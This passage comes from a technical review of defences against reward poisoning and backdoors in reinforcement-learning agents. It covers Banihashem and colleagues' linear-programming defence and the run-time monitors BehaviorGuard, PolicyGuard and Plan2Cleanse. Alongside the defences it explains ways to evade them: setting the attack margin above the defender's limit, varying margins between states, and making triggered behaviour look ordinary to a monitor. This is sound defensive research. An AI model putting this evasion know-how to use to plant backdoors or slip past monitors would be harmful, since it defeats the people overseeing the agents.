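When $p$ is below one half, a large enough $\alpha$ makes this arbitrarily low. When $p$ is one half or more, the worst case is $\alpha = 0$, which gives $0.75 - 0.5p$. The best choice is therefore $p = 0.5$, with a guaranteed score of 0.5. An undefended agent would take "bad" every time and score 0, while an agent that knew the true rewards would score 1. The defender cannot safely take "good" more often, because rewards of 0.25 and 0.75 might be genuine.

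### The general solution

With many states, the defender needs to know how often each policy takes each action in each state. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of steps on which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A policy's score, written $\langle \psi^\pi, R\rangle$, is the sum of its rewards weighted by these shares.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of state-action pairs $(s,a)$ for which the target policy beats $\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}$ by exactly $\epsilon$. A least-cost attacker has no reason to make a change unless it holds up one of these leads. Banihashem and colleagues prove that $R$ is a possible set of true rewards if and only if

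$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta} \alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0$$

The defender doesn't know the sizes $\alpha_{s,a}$, and they have no upper limit. Any policy that loses from one of these corrections could therefore have an arbitrarily bad true score. Ruling out such policies turns the max-min problem into

$$\max_{\psi}\; \langle \psi, \hat R\rangle \quad \text{subject to}\quad \big\langle \psi^{\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger},\, \psi \big\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } (s,a)\in\Theta$$

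where $\psi$ ranges over the shares that some policy can achieve. Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so standard software solves this efficiently. The defence policy $\pi_D$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\psi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')$.

The policy $\pi_D$ is guaranteed to score at least as high under the true rewards as under the altered ones, so $J_{R^0}(\pi_D) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_D)$. The defender can compute the right-hand side from the altered rewards. In the one-state task, both sides equal 0.5.

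This is a lower bound on the defended agent's score and doesn't guarantee that the agent will beat the attacker's policy. If actions have little effect on which states follow, Banihashem and colleagues can bound the remaining damage. In the one-state task, their bound is 0.5, which equals the defended agent's actual loss, while the undefended agent loses 1. If actions strongly affect later states, a condition behind the bound can fail. The defended policy would then be worse than the attacker's by an arbitrarily large amount under some true rewards that fit the defender's data.

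### Guessing the margin

A defender who doesn't know the margin can set an upper limit $\epsilon_D$ on it. If the smallest lead in the altered data is no larger than $\epsilon_D$, the method treats that lead as the attacker's margin.

In the one-state task, the lead is 0.5. If an attack took place, limits of 0.5 and 100 produce the same policy, so guessing too high does no harm. If there was no attack and the true rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, guessing too high makes the agent split its choices and score 0.5 instead of 0.75. Guessing too low is worse, because with a limit of 0.4 the defender decides that nobody has tampered with the rewards and takes "bad" every time.

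An attacker who knows the limit can choose a margin above it. Against a limit of 0.6, a margin of 0.7 defeats the defence completely, and the size of the reward change rises only from 1.06 to 1.20. Banihashem and colleagues recognise this problem and leave the game between attacker and defender to future work.

Their tests used three small environments. The first was a chain of four states. With a true margin of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2, the attacker's policy scored $-0.42$ under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The figure's caption seems to swap the attacker's scores under the true and altered rewards.) The defence recovered about 59% of the loss. The other two environments were a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18, adapted from the maze of Ma and colleagues. In both, the defended agent did clearly better than the attacker's policy as long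 as the limit was at least as large as the margin.

They also added random noise to the rewards, in 100 runs per setting. The defence still beat the attacker's policy on average, but noise added after the attack hurt it more than noise added before. The method looks for leads that match the margin to within 0.0001, and noise moves them off that value. Widening the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score without noise, because the method then included pairs the attacker had not altered.

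### Whether the defence carries over to backdoors

A backdoor is a target policy like any other, and nothing in the mathematics rules it out. Suppose the earlier normal state N and triggered state T both give a reward of 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and each step leads to T with probability 0.01 and to N otherwise, whatever the agent does. To make the agent prefer "bad" in T by a Q-value margin of 0.5, the attacker changes the rewards there to 0.25 for "good" and 0.75 for "bad". The rewards in N don't change, so "good" keeps its Q-value lead of 1 there.

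With a suitable limit on the margin, the defender finds the suspicious lead in T without needing to know that T is a triggered state. The defence policy takes "good" every time in N and half the time in T. It still takes the bad action the other half of the time in T, which may be enough to make a robot fall over.

The assumption of a least-cost attacker is harder to keep in a larger problem. A lead in score equals the lead in Q-value multiplied by how often $\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}$ visits the state. A Q-value lead of 0.5 becomes a score lead of 0.005 in a state that takes up 1% of steps, and 0.25 in one that takes up half of them. If the attack of Zhang and colleagues had altered both states, the defence would find only the lead of 0.005. Comparing Q-values instead of scores would fix this, and the rest of the method would still work because the two leads differ only by a factor that doesn't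 depend on the rewards.

The penalty method creates a further mismatch because its leads fall short of the margin by different amounts in different states. At a coefficient of 20, the lead in the earlier example was 0.463, but a state that needed a swing of 2.5 would get a lead of only 0.439 with the same margin. This difference is far larger than the default tolerance, so a defence built for a perfect attack could miss a slightly imperfect one. An attacker could also deliberately vary the margin between states.

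The defender must also know the transition probabilities and be able to list every state. Banihashem and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, so the method does not apply directly to the robots that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

Whether T appears in the defender's list depends on the type of trigger. A sufficiently detailed model of the clean environment would include the Hopper angle, but not a sticker or patch of pixels that never occurs naturally. The calculation would therefore not specify what the agent should do when it sees such a sticker or patch. These triggers also conflict with the paper's assumption that every policy visits every state with positive probability.

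### Monitoring actions instead of rewards

Someone who buys a finished policy usually has no reward data to examine. Three defences from 2026 analyse the trained agent's behaviour instead, and none requires retraining.

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the agent's action probabilities. In clean runs it records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. During use it computes a drift score at every step,

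$$\tfrac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability. Suppose an agent with two actions normally takes the first with probability 0.8, give or take 0.1. A probability of 0.85 gives a drift score of 0.25, whereas 0.1 gives 49. After five suspicious steps in a row, the guard starts replacing the agent's action, with probability 0.5, by the action that was most common at that point in clean runs.

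The tests covered TrojDRL in four Atari games, BACKDOORL in three competitive games, and MARNet, an attack on cooperating agents. In Breakout, the trigger cut the agent's return from 445 to 33, and the guard raised it to 518. In Seaquest, the return fell from 1,663 to 141 and recovered to 1,656.

A full recovery is surprising, because the replacement action depends only on the step number, not on what is on the screen. This defence might work less well where runs differ more from one another. The delay could also matter, because the pole fell after eight steps in one of Zhang and colleagues' CartPole experiments, and a guard that waits for five steps would have only three left.

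*BehaviorGuard* also claims that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present. Backdoors spread the scores out in Breakout but bunched them together in a sumo game. A user needs measurements from a policy known to be clean to see either effect, because comparing a suspicious policy with its own trigger-free runs only shows what changes when the trigger appears.

*PolicyGuard* needs only the observations and actions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The uncertainty is low for behaviour like that in these episodes and high for unfamiliar behaviour. The model requires complete episodes, so at each step the method attaches endings from recorded episodes to the unfinished one and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the extremes.

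The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. *PolicyGuard* averaged 0.856 against TrojDRL in three Atari games and 0.859 against BACKDOORL in four competitive ones. It did as well when the researchers added the harmful policy with an "if" statement instead of training it into the agent, while several older detectors fell to about 0.5.

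The alarms would be less useful in practice than these averages suggest. Against Q-Incept in Pong, the method caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. If the trigger were present in 1% of 10,000 steps, the method would raise about 75 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Its detection theorem also assumes the hard part, that triggered behaviour lies farther from the clean recordings than normal behaviour does.

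That assumption can fail when the trigger lies inside the normal state space. If the agent enters the trigger range while the defender is recording supposedly clean episodes, the data will include the harmful action. At one visit per 100,000 steps, 20,000 episodes of 200 steps would contain about 40 such visits. That is probably too few to make the action look normal, but rare states may then look suspicious even when the agent behaves well in them.

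*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger before deployment, treating the search as a game against the agent. It tries sequences of opponent moves, or changes to parts of the screen, in a simulator, and uses tree search to concentrate on those that reduce the agent's reward most. At deployment, if an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, the defence simulates alternative actions and takes the one that does best over the next few steps.

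Tests of the search used backdoors built with the BACKDOORL method in two robot races and a mobile-network simulator. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which each method found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse, an earlier defence, trains a second agent to look for triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
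| Network, trigger usually works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger seldom works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. Correcting the behaviour was harder. In the humanoid race, the agent's win rate under attack rose from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent's rate was 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead in a simulator rather than from removing the backdoor. In the ant race, the defended agent won 31.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% with PolicyCleanse. In Pong, against a backdoor made with SleeperNets, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.95, where a perfect score is 1.

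Each replacement action in the robot races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. The defender also has to trust the simulator, which is no help if the simulator's supplier planted the backdoor.

### What small reward distortion hides

Suppose one attacker teaches "bad" in T by changing each reward there by 0.75, and another by changing each by 10. A check on the training rewards would find the second attack more easily. But if both agents learn the same policy, a run-time monitor that sees only their observations and actions has the same evidence in both cases, so it will flag both agents or neither.

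In practice the amount of distortion can affect behaviour a little, because some agents choose at random with probabilities that depend on the Q-values. If those probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q}$, a lead of 0.5 makes the agent take "bad" 62% of the time, while the lead of 19 from the larger change makes the agent almost certain to take it. The smaller change might therefore produce less drift, but it also produces a weaker backdoor.

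The BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and Plan2Cleanse papers don't test these defences against a distortion-minimising attack. The closest attack tested is the inception attack of Rathbun and colleagues, which keeps altered rewards within their natural range but doesn't minimise the changes. The table compares it with more ordinary attacks. Recovery is the share of lost performance that a defence restores, and exceeds 1 if the defended agent does better than the original agent did without a trigger. BIRD and SHINE are older defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent.

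| Defence | Measure | Ordinary attacks | Inception attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Recovery | 0.883 | 0.641 |
| SHINE | Recovery | 1.074 | 0.722 |
| BehaviorGuard | Recovery | 1.054 | 1.090 |
| PolicyGuard, Pong | AUROC | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| PolicyGuard, Breakout | AUROC | 0.869 | 0.864 |

The recovery figures may average over different tasks, so only the large differences between them are informative. The two defences that, according to *BehaviorGuard*, depend on reward anomalies did worse when the reward changes were hidden, while the two that monitor behaviour were hardly affected. We would expect this result from the argument about identical policies.

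An attacker who wants to escape a run-time monitor has to make the harmful behaviour itself look ordinary. *PolicyGuard* tests such an attack in two competitive games. The attacker moved the harmful actions closer to normal ones until the model's uncertainty matched that of clean play. The agent then learned the backdoor only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and above that level its normal play got worse and the uncertainty rose again. *BehaviorGuard* leaves attackers who minimise drift to future work.

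Zhang and colleagues' attack isn't disguised in this way. Its Hopper trigger covers one degree of a roughly 23-degree range, and the robot loses most of its return when the trigger is active. A tester who started the robot at random angles within that range would have about a 99% chance of hitting the trigger at least once in 100 runs, however small the reward changes were. But the tester would have to think of varying the angle, and a trigger that depended on several readings at once would take far longer to find.
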